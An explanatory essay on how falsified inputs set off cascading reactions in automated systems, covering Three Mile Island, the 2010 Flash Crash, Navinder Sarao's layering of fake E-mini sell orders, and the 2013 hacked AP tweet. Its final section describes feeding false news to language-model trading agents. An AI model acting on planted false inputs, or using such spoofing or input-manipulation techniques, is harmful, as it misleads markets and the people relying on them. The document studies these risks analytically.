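# How adversaries can trigger automated systems into unintended escalation

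## How a small deception can set off a large automated reaction

Many systems in finance, defence and computing act on data from sensors and feeds without waiting for a person to check it. Trading programs sell when prices fall, air-defence batteries track incoming objects and can fire on them, and security software disconnects computers that appear to be under attack. An adversary who can falsify some of that data can use someone else's system to cause damage. Even a small deception may cause great damage, because one automatic response often becomes the input to the next, and the damage may exceed what the adversary wanted. Research on the problem comes from accident studies, military strategy and the study of financial markets, and several of the best-known cases involved no adversary.

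The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began with a leaking seal. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), moisture from the leak got into an unrelated system, which switched off two working pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. Automatic safety devices then shut down the turbines and started emergency pumps, but somebody had left a valve in the emergency line closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated, control rods dropped into the core, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam and then failed to close. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one. By then part of the core had melted. Nobody died, and the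 cleanup cost a billion dollars.

The trigger is the false or hostile input that starts an automated reaction, which at Three Mile Island was the moisture. The amplifier is the part of a system, or the interaction of several parts, that makes the reaction larger than the trigger. At Three Mile Island, safety devices responded to conditions that other devices had just created, while two valves were in the wrong position. Escalation is the growth of the consequences beyond the trigger's direct effect, in this case from two stopped pumps to a ruined reactor. In a market, escalation is a cascade of selling, and in a conflict it is a rise in violence.

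It helps to distinguish the trigger from the amplifier because each needs a different repair. A better seal removes one trigger but leaves the amplifier in place for the next. For any incident, it is worth asking what the trigger was, what amplified it, what stopped it, and whether there was an adversary. At Three Mile Island, people stopped the accident by slowly working out which valve was open. The question about an adversary is easy to skip, and the answer can be surprising, as in 1983, when sunlight on clouds set off a Soviet missile alarm.

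### Normal accidents

The reactor's builder, Babcock and Wilcox, blamed one stuck valve and operators who had not followed procedure. The sociologist Charles Perrow rejected that explanation in his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. He called the event a normal accident, meaning one that a system's structure will eventually produce however good its staff and parts are. Several things fail together in such an accident, and their combined effect far exceeds that of the separate faults. Perrow wrote that "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand". People can understand the warnings and recognize the operators' errors only after someone has reconstructed what happened.

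Perrow's article describes an indicator in the control room that read "closed" while the relief valve was open, because it showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators were acting on false information, though no one had set out to deceive them.

Perrow concluded that in a normal accident "the particular trigger is relatively insignificant; the interaction is significant". An earlier incident supports him. In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident in Pennsylvania, the same kind of relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency water because one gauge showed pressure rising. The fault and the human response were much the same in both plants, but Davis-Besse had slack because it was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and its staff found the faulty valve before the core suffered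 any damage.

Perrow calls the absence of slack "tight coupling". Parts are tightly coupled when the link between them is so fast or rigid that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. The steam generators in the Babcock and Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other firms' designs. His other condition is complexity, meaning that parts affect one another outside the sequence the designers had in mind, as when a leaking seal affected two healthy pumps. A plant can have either property without the other, but Perrow worried about plants with both.

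Perrow points out, however, that loose coupling muffles warnings. In the nuclear industry, for example, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox wrote a memo about the operators' mistake at Davis-Besse, and it was still passing between offices when Three Mile Island failed. Extra safety equipment also has a drawback, because it adds parts that can interact. The publisher's account of *Normal Accidents*, the book that grew out of Perrow's work, cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

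How far to follow Perrow is disputed. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) argued in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist because no effort can make them safe. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarising Perrow (1999) for hospitals, compares the theory with the less pessimistic high-reliability theory, which relies more on training and discipline. Perrow's strong claim is also hard to refute, since a plant that has run safely for forty years may only have been lucky. But the argument here needs only the weaker claim that nobody can list every interaction in a complex system in advance. Some harmful chains will therefore stay hidden until something sets them off, and an adversary can look for them.

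### When an opponent looks for the failure

Scharre's 2016 report on weapons that would select targets on their own observes that armed forces, unlike the staff of a power station, cannot assume that everyone involved wants their systems to run safely, because they build those systems for use against somebody. Opponents withhold information and rush decisions, and the two sides' machines interact in combinations that neither could test beforehand. An opponent can also attack the system itself by breaking into it, by spoofing (feeding it false data), or by learning its predictable responses and exploiting them. Scharre calls this last method behavioural hacking. It requires no break-in, because if a rule always produces the same action from the same input, anyone who can supply the input can cause the action.

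An opponent also makes rare combinations of faults more likely. Suppose a disaster requires three independent faults at once, and each is present one time in a hundred. All three will coincide by chance one time in a million. An opponent who can create one of the faults at will only has to wait for the other two, which coincide one time in ten thousand, and an opponent who can create all three doesn't have to wait. An engineer who estimates safety from past accidents will miss this, because those accidents happened by chance.

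Scharre's report gives two more reasons why an automated reaction can grow large. First, every copy of a program has the same flaw, whereas thousands of people rarely make the same mistake at the same time. Second, stock exchange regulators can impose circuit breakers, rules that halt or slow an automated process when it crosses a limit, but nobody has the authority to call a halt in a war.

Scharre's evidence is stronger on accidents than on opponents deliberately causing them. Most of the cases in the report are purely accidental. The main exception is the stock-market crash of May 2010, whose causes he describes as heavily disputed. In 2016, he was mostly inferring from motive and opportunity that opponents would seek out normal accidents.

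### What the adversary wants

Adversaries have different aims, and their aims affect what will stop them. Some want the large outcome itself. A saboteur who hopes to crash a market or exhaust an enemy's missile stocks will choose the moment when the system is most sensitive, and will try again if a safeguard stops the first attempt.

Others set off a much larger reaction than they intended. Navinder Sarao, the London trader whose fake orders US authorities linked to the 2010 crash, was trading for profit. Strategists use the term "inadvertent escalation" when a deliberate act leads to escalation that the person or government behind it did not expect. Those responsible may be criminals, bored hackers or a government that thinks it is running a minor intelligence operation.

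The last possibility is that a third party wants two states to clash. If it can make one state's sensors show an attack by the other, it does not need to fire anything itself. This is called catalytic escalation, and it depends on secrecy more than the other schemes do.

Punishment and public warnings can deter someone who wants a small gain. Such a person has every reason to stay below the level at which the whole system reacts, but does not know where that level is, and often the system's owners do not know either. Punishment and warnings will not do much against a saboteur who wants a collapse. A third party's plot against two targets fails if the targets compare what they have seen before acting, so even enemies have a reason to keep a telephone line open. But the victim of a false input seldom knows at the time which of these people is behind it, or whether anyone is.

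### Accident, misuse or structure

That uncertainty makes it hard to apply the usual way of sorting AI risks, which starts from who or what is at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a prevailing division between misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. They add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of the people who use it. These changes can lead to harm even if nobody abuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. Their example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and on one prominent but contested reading this helped to bring on the First World War.

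Harm caused by deceiving an automated system is hard to classify as either misuse or accident. It differs from ordinary misuse because the system's owner is operating it for a legitimate purpose, and from an ordinary accident because someone meant to do harm, or at least to cheat. The harm requires both a hostile act and a flaw in the system, since the flaw stays dormant until someone exploits it and a system without the flaw would absorb the one bad reading. Someone who treats the case as misuse will pursue the attacker but leave in place the flaw that amplified the deception, while someone who treats it as an accident will fix that flaw but forget that an opponent will look for another.

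Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly object that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step before the harm. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. This is close to the case for studying amplifiers, and of the three categories, structural risk comes closest to describing the problem. But the analogy leaves out that an adversary looks for the steepest slope, so the trigger and the slope are no longer independent.

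Few people who use these categories treat them as mutually exclusive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a complement to the other two, and a later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, explicitly says that it overlaps with them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead divide the field into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend) and systemic risk. They put attacks on AI systems under misuse and list accidents as something that worsens every other risk, so when an adversary deceives a machine, the attack and the resulting accident fall in different chapters. They concede that many documented risks fit no single category.

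Dividing an incident into stages works better here than dividing it by blame. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the initiating failure, its propagation, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any means of recovery. The paper is about human extinction, a much larger matter, but its first two stages are nearly the same as the trigger and the amplifier. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step does not establish the whole chain. The same caution applies here, since showing that an attacker can fool a sensor does not show that the attacker can start a war.

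### The gain of a loop

How much an amplifier enlarges a trigger depends on one number above all, the gain: the average number of further reactions that each reaction provokes. Call it g. The trigger causes one reaction, that reaction causes g more on average, each of those causes g more again, and the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If g is below 1, the terms shrink and their sum, T, is finite. This total consists of the first reaction plus g new chains, each with the same average size T as the original. So T = 1 + gT, and therefore T = 1/(1 − g).

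The total is 2 reactions at a gain of 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 100 at 0.99. A small increase in gain therefore matters much more when the gain is already high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a reaction, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A system can absorb small shocks for years and then, after a modest change in how its parts respond to one another, react very strongly to the same shock. An adversary who can tell when the gain is high can set off a large reaction without a bigger trigger.

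When the gain is 1 or more, the average total number of reactions is infinite, and on average the reactions continue until something outside the loop intervenes. Each reaction provokes a varying number of others, so an individual chain may die out early even when the gain is above 1. At a gain of exactly 1, every chain eventually dies out despite the infinite average, while above 1 some chains never die out by themselves.

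Physicists use the same mathematics for neutrons in a reactor. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) applied it to trading in E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 index of US shares, from 1998 to 2010, to estimate how many further price changes each price change provoked. The estimate was about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, a rise that coincided with the spread of algorithmic trading. On 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. By the formula, that rise increases the number of price changes caused by one outside shock from fewer than 4 to 20. The estimated gain had stayed within its normal range on 27 April 2010, when prices fell by a comparable amount after a rating agency cut Greece's credit rating. That earlier fall looked like a response to news, whereas the May crash looked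 like the market reacting to its own price changes.

The contrast is more convincing than the exact figures. The model counts price changes but ignores their size and direction. It also assumes that outside news arrives at a steady rate within each window of ten to thirty minutes, so it could count a sudden burst of news as feedback. With one-hour windows, the model failed its statistical test more than half the time. Filimonov and Sornette think their figures are, if anything, too low, because short windows cut off the influence of earlier events.

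Even a perfect estimate of g would leave out a good deal, including the limits on how far a reaction can grow. Missiles run out, traders reach their risk limits, and eventually every machine with a given flaw has already reacted. The gain falls as the chain uses up whatever can still respond, so a loop that starts with g above 1 need not grow forever. A missile battery, however, may not stop until it has fired all its missiles.

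The formula also leaves out how quickly reactions follow one another. Suppose that each reaction provokes two more, so that there have been 2,047 reactions after ten rounds. If a round takes a second and a person needs ten seconds to understand the screen and reach the switch, all 2,047 happen before the person can stop the chain. If a round takes a minute, the same person can stop it after the first reaction. The gain is the same in both cases, but the faster chain is more tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense. Scharre includes the delay in his definition of damage potential, which is the harm a system can do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person corrects it.

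The model also averages over human judgement. Someone who doubts an alarm and doesn't pass it on reduces the gain at that point to zero, while someone who trusts a false instrument can raise it. The operators at Three Mile Island throttled the emergency water because a gauge reading seemed to justify it, and some of the builder's experts also feared leaving it running.

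## The 2010 Flash Crash and Navinder Sarao's fake orders

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either movement. Five years later, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in suburban London, of contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to carry out. He later admitted placing them, but economists who studied the same market disagree about whether they had much to do with the crash.

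### How the market worked

The crash began in the market for E-mini futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. An E-mini contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, which came to a little over $50,000 in May 2010. The two sides settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares. Some investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market, and others use them to hedge. If the market falls, an investor who owns shares and has sold futures gains on the futures roughly what the shares lose.

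All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic exchange owned by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) that nobody has yet accepted. Prices move in steps of a quarter of an index point, called ticks. If the best bid is 1,100.00 and the best ask is 1,100.25, nothing trades until somebody accepts one of those prices. Everyone can see how many contracts are on offer at each of the ten best prices on either side, but not who placed the orders or how many separate orders make up each total.

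The orders waiting in the book provide liquidity, the ability to trade large amounts without moving the price much. When bids are scarce, a large sale uses up the best bid, then the next one down, and so on.

Much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, which identify the accounts on both sides. It identifies the accounts that traded heavily but kept returning to a small position. These accounts act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers who arrive at different times. But no intermediary in the E-mini market was required to keep buying when prices fell.

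### The afternoon of 6 May

Shares had been falling for hours before the crash. Slides presented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) at a meeting later that month show the S&P 500 down 1.78 per cent at 2:00 p.m. Eastern time and 4.35 per cent at 2:40 p.m. At its lowest point, between 2:45 and 2:47, it was down 8.58 per cent, so about half of the day's fall came before the plunge. The most widely used account of what happened next is the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

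At 2:32 p.m., as prices swung and bids grew scarce, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Researchers have since identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

At first, high-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs absorbed the sales. Arbitrageurs buy something in one market while selling its equivalent for slightly more in another. Here, they bought E-minis in Chicago and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks it. This spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

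The steep fall began at about 2:41 p.m., and the E-mini lost 3 per cent in the next three minutes. By then, high-frequency traders were reselling the contracts they had bought, mostly to one another. According to the staff report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in the last seconds before trading stopped, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. At 2:45 the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. By 2:45:28 the buy side of the book held fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of what it had held at the start of the day.

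At that moment an automatic safeguard at the CME halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The CME's executive chairman, Duffy (2010), told a Senate committee that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and climbed to 1,097 in the next three minutes. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the plunge.

Many individual shares traded at their most extreme prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. Small investors had left their brokers stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell a share once its price falls to a set level. The fall triggered these orders just as buyers were disappearing. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

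### What made the fall so large

Waddell & Reed's program had no price limit, but it was supposed to adjust its pace to the market by selling at 9 per cent of trading volume. That makes sense as long as heavy volume means plenty of willing buyers. At that rate, selling 75,000 contracts requires a total volume of about 833,000. Average volume in those years was about 1.7 million contracts a day, so the sale would normally have taken roughly half a day. On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes. Some of the volume that set its pace came from fast traders buying and selling the same contracts among themselves, which did not increase the number of people who wanted to own them.

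So the sales raised volume, and higher volume sped up the sales. This loop alone would not necessarily have run away. In the gain model, it reaches a gain of 1 only if each contract the program sells changes hands about 11 times in the next minute, since 9 per cent of 11 is about one further sale. But other loops were running at the same time, including the stop orders and the retreat of buyers from a falling market.

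The CME objected to the staff report's focus on this one seller. In a statement reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale. It added that market sentiment was evident before the sale started, and that the orders were legitimate hedging.

The percentages are right, but volume is the wrong measure because it counts a contract every time it changes hands. The relevant measure is how many contracts the intermediaries were prepared to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, and Waddell & Reed wanted to sell more than 12 times that number. No other trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day that year. The CME's claim that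 the sale was legitimate is better supported. Nobody has suggested that Waddell & Reed wanted a crash, and it lost money by selling into one.

There is also some dispute about how aggressively the program traded. The data firm Nanex argued that it never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting bids. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, using the company's own trading records, found that half of its orders were market orders, which take the best price available, and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price.

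Kirilenko and colleagues found that second-by-second changes in the holdings of high-frequency traders, the obvious suspects, had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as on the three days before it. These traders habitually bought just before the price rose, often taking the last contracts on offer at the old price. Slower intermediaries behaved differently during the crash. Someone monitoring the fast programs for malfunction would therefore have seen their usual behavior, even though the selling pressure around them had changed. The study does not establish how far prices would have fallen without the high-frequency traders, who could have made the fall worse even while following an unchanged rule.

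Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on how trading in the same index was split between markets. Normally, if the E-mini gets cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy it, which supports its price. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that this arbitrage broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the halt, and did not recover until about 2:53:33. The E-mini therefore lost an important group of buyers when buyers were most needed.

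Messages between the two markets were still getting through. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same main title), found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to Chicago prices within 7 or 8 milliseconds right up to the halt. They conjecture that arbitrageurs kept making trades that looked profitable but could not unwind their positions while prices moved only one way, so the positions grew until they reached the limits set by the arbitrageurs' clearing firms. If so, rules that protected each firm from ruin helped to remove buyers from the market as a whole.

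### The five-second halt

The CME's Stop Logic safeguard interrupts cascades of stop orders. When a falling price triggers one stop order in the futures market, the resulting sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points (24 ticks) in either direction, the exchange's computer blocks it and pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

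Only an imminent price jump triggers the halt, so a long slide made up of small steps will not set it off. On 6 May the E-mini lost nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes before the halt began. The halt also covered only the E-mini, so shares such as Accenture kept falling in New York. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for individual shares.

Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is going on but long for a trading program, and the halt let bids collect without further sales wiping them out. The staff report, like most accounts, credits the halt with ending the fall. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because in their data prices kept slipping for about 15 seconds after trading resumed, then rose at the same time as a problem in a separate stream of price data paused.

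Trades in SPY off the public exchanges made up about 18 per cent of its volume on 6 May. From 2:42:45, some reports of these trades arrived late, and the delay grew. The rules required firms to mark a report as late only once the delay reached 90 seconds, which happened at 2:46:18. Until then, the data feed alternated between current and outdated prices. Aldrich and colleagues counted 878 quarter-second intervals that day in which the highest and lowest reported prices were more than 50 cents apart, compared with six across the other 33 days they examined.

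Programs that could not tell what SPY was worth may have stopped trading until the confusion ended. It is equally possible that firms reported late because the market was too busy, and that the late reports did no harm. Aldrich and colleagues call their own remarks "preliminary and tenuous". On their account, the halt may have given the late reports time to catch up. But they also found that the usual millisecond link between Chicago and Nasdaq disappeared after the halt and did not return until about 2:55, so the halt did not return everything to normal.

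### How the fake orders worked

In markets, spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao did this by having an ordinary trading platform modified, starting in June 2009, so that it could place and move several large orders at once. The CFTC calls the result the layering algorithm.

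When Sarao switched it on, the program placed four to six sell orders at successive prices, usually starting three or four ticks above the best ask. They averaged 504 contracts each, while other traders' orders averaged seven. Whenever the market price moved, the program moved all the orders with it, so they stayed close enough for everyone to see but too far away to be likely to trade. The program eventually cancelled them, and over 99 per cent never resulted in a trade.

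Other traders saw a sudden surplus of contracts for sale. Many trading programs compare the number of contracts on offer with the number that buyers want, since a surplus may mean that the price is about to drop. According to the CFTC, those programs and their owners reacted to the false surplus and the price slipped. Sarao had been selling real contracts, which he then bought back for less. Once he switched his program off, the price typically recovered, and he profited from the rise too. A cycle usually lasted less than six minutes. He then waited two or three minutes for the price to recover before starting again, and he ran this cycle 31 times on 4 May 2010.

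An offer to sell is normally believable because anyone may accept it, and the person who made it then has to sell. Programs that treat the order book as evidence of supply and demand rely on that risk. Sarao's orders carried hardly any risk of being accepted. On 6 May his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded as a result. The exchange's display also helped him because it showed only the total at each price, so nobody looking at the book could tell that the large totals at several neighbouring prices came from one man.

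This was behavioural hacking in Scharre's sense, and it earned Sarao very little on each trade. On the twelve days the CFTC examined most closely, he made about $6.4 million from trades worth $93.1 billion, or roughly seven cents for every $1,000.

The CME could notice Sarao more easily than other traders could, because it knew which account had placed each order. He was the fifth-largest trader of E-minis on 4 May, and on the days that the CFTC singled out, he accounted for at least 60 per cent of the total volume of changes to sell orders in the market. Yet later that month Duffy told the Senate committee that the exchange had reviewed the most significant trading around the crash and found no sign of improper activity.

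On 6 May Sarao first used the program at 10:20 a.m. Eastern time, for six minutes. His longest cycle ran from 12:17 p.m. to 2:40 p.m. It started with five orders totalling 3,000 contracts, and a sixth at about 2:13 raised the total to 3,600. The CFTC valued these orders at between $170 million and just over $200 million, and calculated that they made up 20 to 29 per cent of the entire sell side of the book. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also placed 135 large sell orders by hand, and he cancelled 132 of them before any part had traded. By 2:40, as buyers withdrew, the program's 3,600 contracts nearly equalled the entire buy side.

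The London Economic reports that Sarao earned nearly a million dollars on the day of the crash. That would be well above his daily average of about $530,000 for the twelve days in the complaint, but close to the $876,823 he made on 4 May, when there was no crash.

### The case against Sarao

The CFTC filed its complaint under seal on 17 April 2015. Four days later, British police arrested Sarao at home at the request of the US Department of Justice, which had prepared its own criminal charges. The CFTC (2015) accused him of using the layering program on over 400 trading days and put his total profit from E-minis since April 2010 at more than $40 million. That figure covers all his E-mini trading, not only the part that depended on fake orders.

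In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The civil case ended that month with a consent order, a settlement that a judge approves. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports a penalty of about $25.7 million, the surrender of $12.9 million in profits, and a permanent ban on trading.

As part of the settlement, Sarao admitted the allegations in the complaint and the court's findings, including the finding that his actions contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on 6 May. The court's order connects the imbalance to the crash by citing the preliminary report that CFTC and SEC staff wrote in 2010, before anyone had accused Sarao. According to that report, an imbalance contributed to the loss of liquidity, which contributed to the crash together with other events.

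Sarao's admission is strong evidence of what he did and intended, because he was the one person who knew. It is much weaker evidence of the effect on the market, because he had no special knowledge of how other people's programs had responded and he had good reasons to settle.

Sarao originally faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum of 380 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). On 28 January 2020, Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to a year of home confinement and the four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats. They also accepted that he was not motivated by greed. Both sides described him as autistic and said he treated trading as a video game in which the aim was to collect points.

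### Whether he caused the crash

The timing looks bad for Sarao, because he stopped layering only about one minute before the plunge and kept placing large orders by hand while it was under way. The complaint gives times in Central time, an hour behind New York, so a reader who misses the difference could conclude that he stopped layering an hour before the plunge.

But the timing is also a problem for the CFTC's case. According to the CFTC, the price usually rose when Sarao cancelled his layered sell orders, because the false selling pressure had gone. On 6 May he cancelled sell orders almost as large as the entire buy side of the order book, and the price collapsed. The orders may already have frightened buyers off, and those buyers may not have returned within a minute, but that is not the pattern the CFTC documented on the other days.

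With its complaint, the CFTC filed a declaration by the finance professor Terry Hendershott to show that Sarao's orders moved prices. Hendershott said Sarao aimed his layers of sell orders at the fourth to seventh best prices. According to Aldrich and colleagues, government experts concluded that large order imbalances that far from the best price significantly affect later prices.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full order book, recorded to the millisecond. They confirmed that the imbalance on 6 May was real and unusually large in the half-hour before the crash. Orders at the four best prices looked fairly balanced, and the surplus of sell orders was further back, where Sarao had placed his. They then measured how well the imbalance in one five-second period predicted the price change over the next, using 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011, two from each month.

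Adding 2,400 contracts, the typical size of Sarao's layers, at the fourth to seventh best prices was associated with a price fall of only 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent. By comparison, the E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt. In a more elaborate model that followed the effect for two minutes, it remained no more than about 0.02 basis points.

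By a rough calculation, this is far from the CFTC's version. The calculation assumes that Sarao's orders stayed at their full size of 3,600 contracts throughout the long cycle's 143 minutes, which is generous to the CFTC, and that they pushed the price down by the same amount every five seconds. The pushes would then add up to about 35 basis points, while the price fell by 361 during that time. The complaint says that his actions contributed to the conditions behind this fall, which is compatible with a share of a tenth or less.

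Hendershott's raw numbers are closer to his critics' than this may suggest. The regression by Aldrich and colleagues that most resembles Hendershott's gave an effect of similar size in the same direction. But they could not distinguish that effect from chance, and it reversed when they left out the day of the crash.

However, the critics' test measures an average effect over 34 days, most of them uneventful, so it could miss an effect that appears only when buyers are scarce and the gain is close to 1. The result for the fourth to seventh prices was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that Sarao happened to be busy on a day when prices fell for other reasons. But the result would look the same if distant orders mattered only in a fragile market, and one crash is not enough evidence to distinguish the two explanations. They concede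 that nobody can now rule out the possibility that some programs searched the distant part of the book for signals and left the market because of what they found.

The market may well have been fragile enough. The economists Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that order-flow toxicity was abnormally high in the hours before the crash. High toxicity is a sign that intermediaries risk losing money to better-informed customers. Aldrich and colleagues also built a simple simulation to see how a crash could start without any news. In it, two fast traders follow the price when it moves two ticks in the same direction, while a third participant, representing everyone else, trades at random. A run counts as a crash if the price moves by 5 per cent within about a minute.

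When ordinary traders took 80 per cent of the turns in the simulation, none of 100 runs crashed. At 70 per cent, 11 did, and at 50 per cent, 53 did. Adding a large seller like Waddell & Reed raised these figures to 2, 22 and 68, a much smaller effect than that of ordinary traders leaving. The simulation shows that a crash of this kind can happen without a spoofer. It cannot establish that real fast traders chased prices, because the modellers programmed the simulated ones to do so.

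Sarao's trading record also suggests that his orders alone were not enough to cause the crash. The CFTC found that he used the layering program on at least 442 trading days, and the market crashed on only one of them. Order books had shown similar imbalances in late April and early May 2010 without a crash. At most, his orders contributed in combination with other factors, including nervous traders and a very large sale made without regard to price. Aldrich and colleagues think the crash would probably have happened without him, and the staff report had explained it without mentioning him.

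Sarao appears to have deliberately deceived other people's programs for small profits, and in doing so he may have weakened a market that was already close to failing. The evidence does not show that he caused the crash. If he did contribute, the escalation was inadvertent, since neither the CFTC nor the prosecutors claimed that he wanted a collapse.

Sarao could not have predicted the crash, because he could not see Waddell & Reed's instructions to its program or the arbitrageurs' risk limits. In his experience on earlier days, the price had dipped a little and recovered, and he kept spoofing for years after the crash without setting off another. US sentencing guidelines for fraud count financial harm that was "reasonably foreseeable", so Aldrich and colleagues argued that the crash should not lengthen his sentence.

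## False news fed to trading programs, from the 2013 hacked AP tweet to language-model traders

Sarao's fake orders reached other people's programs through the exchange's order book. Many trading programs also act on news. Publishing a false report is safer than placing a fake order, because another trader can accept the order and hold whoever placed it to the price.

### The hijacked Associated Press account

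Just after 1 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." Hackers had taken over the account, and there were no explosions. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large US companies, fell from 14,699 to 14,555, according to the International Business Times. The broader S&P 500 lost 0.93 per cent. The AP and the White House denied the report, prices recovered within minutes, and most indexes finished the day well up, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

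Reuters estimated that the fall wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, while WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gave $121 billion. These estimates apply the fall in price to every share, although only a small fraction of shares changed hands in those minutes. Most owners lost nothing because prices recovered before they sold. People who sold near the bottom lost money, and whoever bought from them gained.

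The Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, soon claimed responsibility, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*. That claim is evidence of who broke into the account, but it doesn't show what they expected to happen. Because the hackers had a political cause, they may have wanted only to embarrass a news agency and frighten its readers, in which case the fall in share prices was inadvertent escalation. But a group that wanted to hurt the US economy or profit from a bet on falling prices could have sent the same message.

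### How a program turns words into orders

Machine-readable news was already common in 2013. Fortune (2013) described services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tag news articles so trading programs can process them. A simple program then scores the words and sells if the score is low enough. A sentence containing "bombing", "White House", "Obama" and "injured" would presumably get a very negative score. From 2009, the software company Streambase also let trading firms feed tweets into their programs.

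Newer systems use language models, which can handle sentences that no list of keywords covers. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a typical one in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. A language model identifies the company a headline is about and scores the headline from −1 (bad for the share) to 1 (good). The system combines this score with a price forecast to decide whether to buy, hold or sell. The system in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) also merges reports of the same story before scoring them, so a story does not gain influence just because many outlets repeat it.

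In the most recent designs, the language model receives both news and market data and chooses the order itself. This makes it an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools rather than only returning text. A language model is much better than a keyword list at interpreting sentences, but the hacked AP tweet about the White House was clear, and nothing in its meaning indicated that it was false.

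### Programs or people?

Much of the press blamed trading programs for the 2013 fall. The Week quoted the journalist Christopher Matthews, who thought "the proliferation of high-frequency trading" was the real culprit, rather than the hacker. Rogow (2013) gave a more detailed account in the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*. In that account, a program that searched for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" started the selling, and fast programs that follow price movements joined in. If it is right, the tweet triggered the fall and both kinds of program amplified it, though the second kind didn't need to process the tweet.

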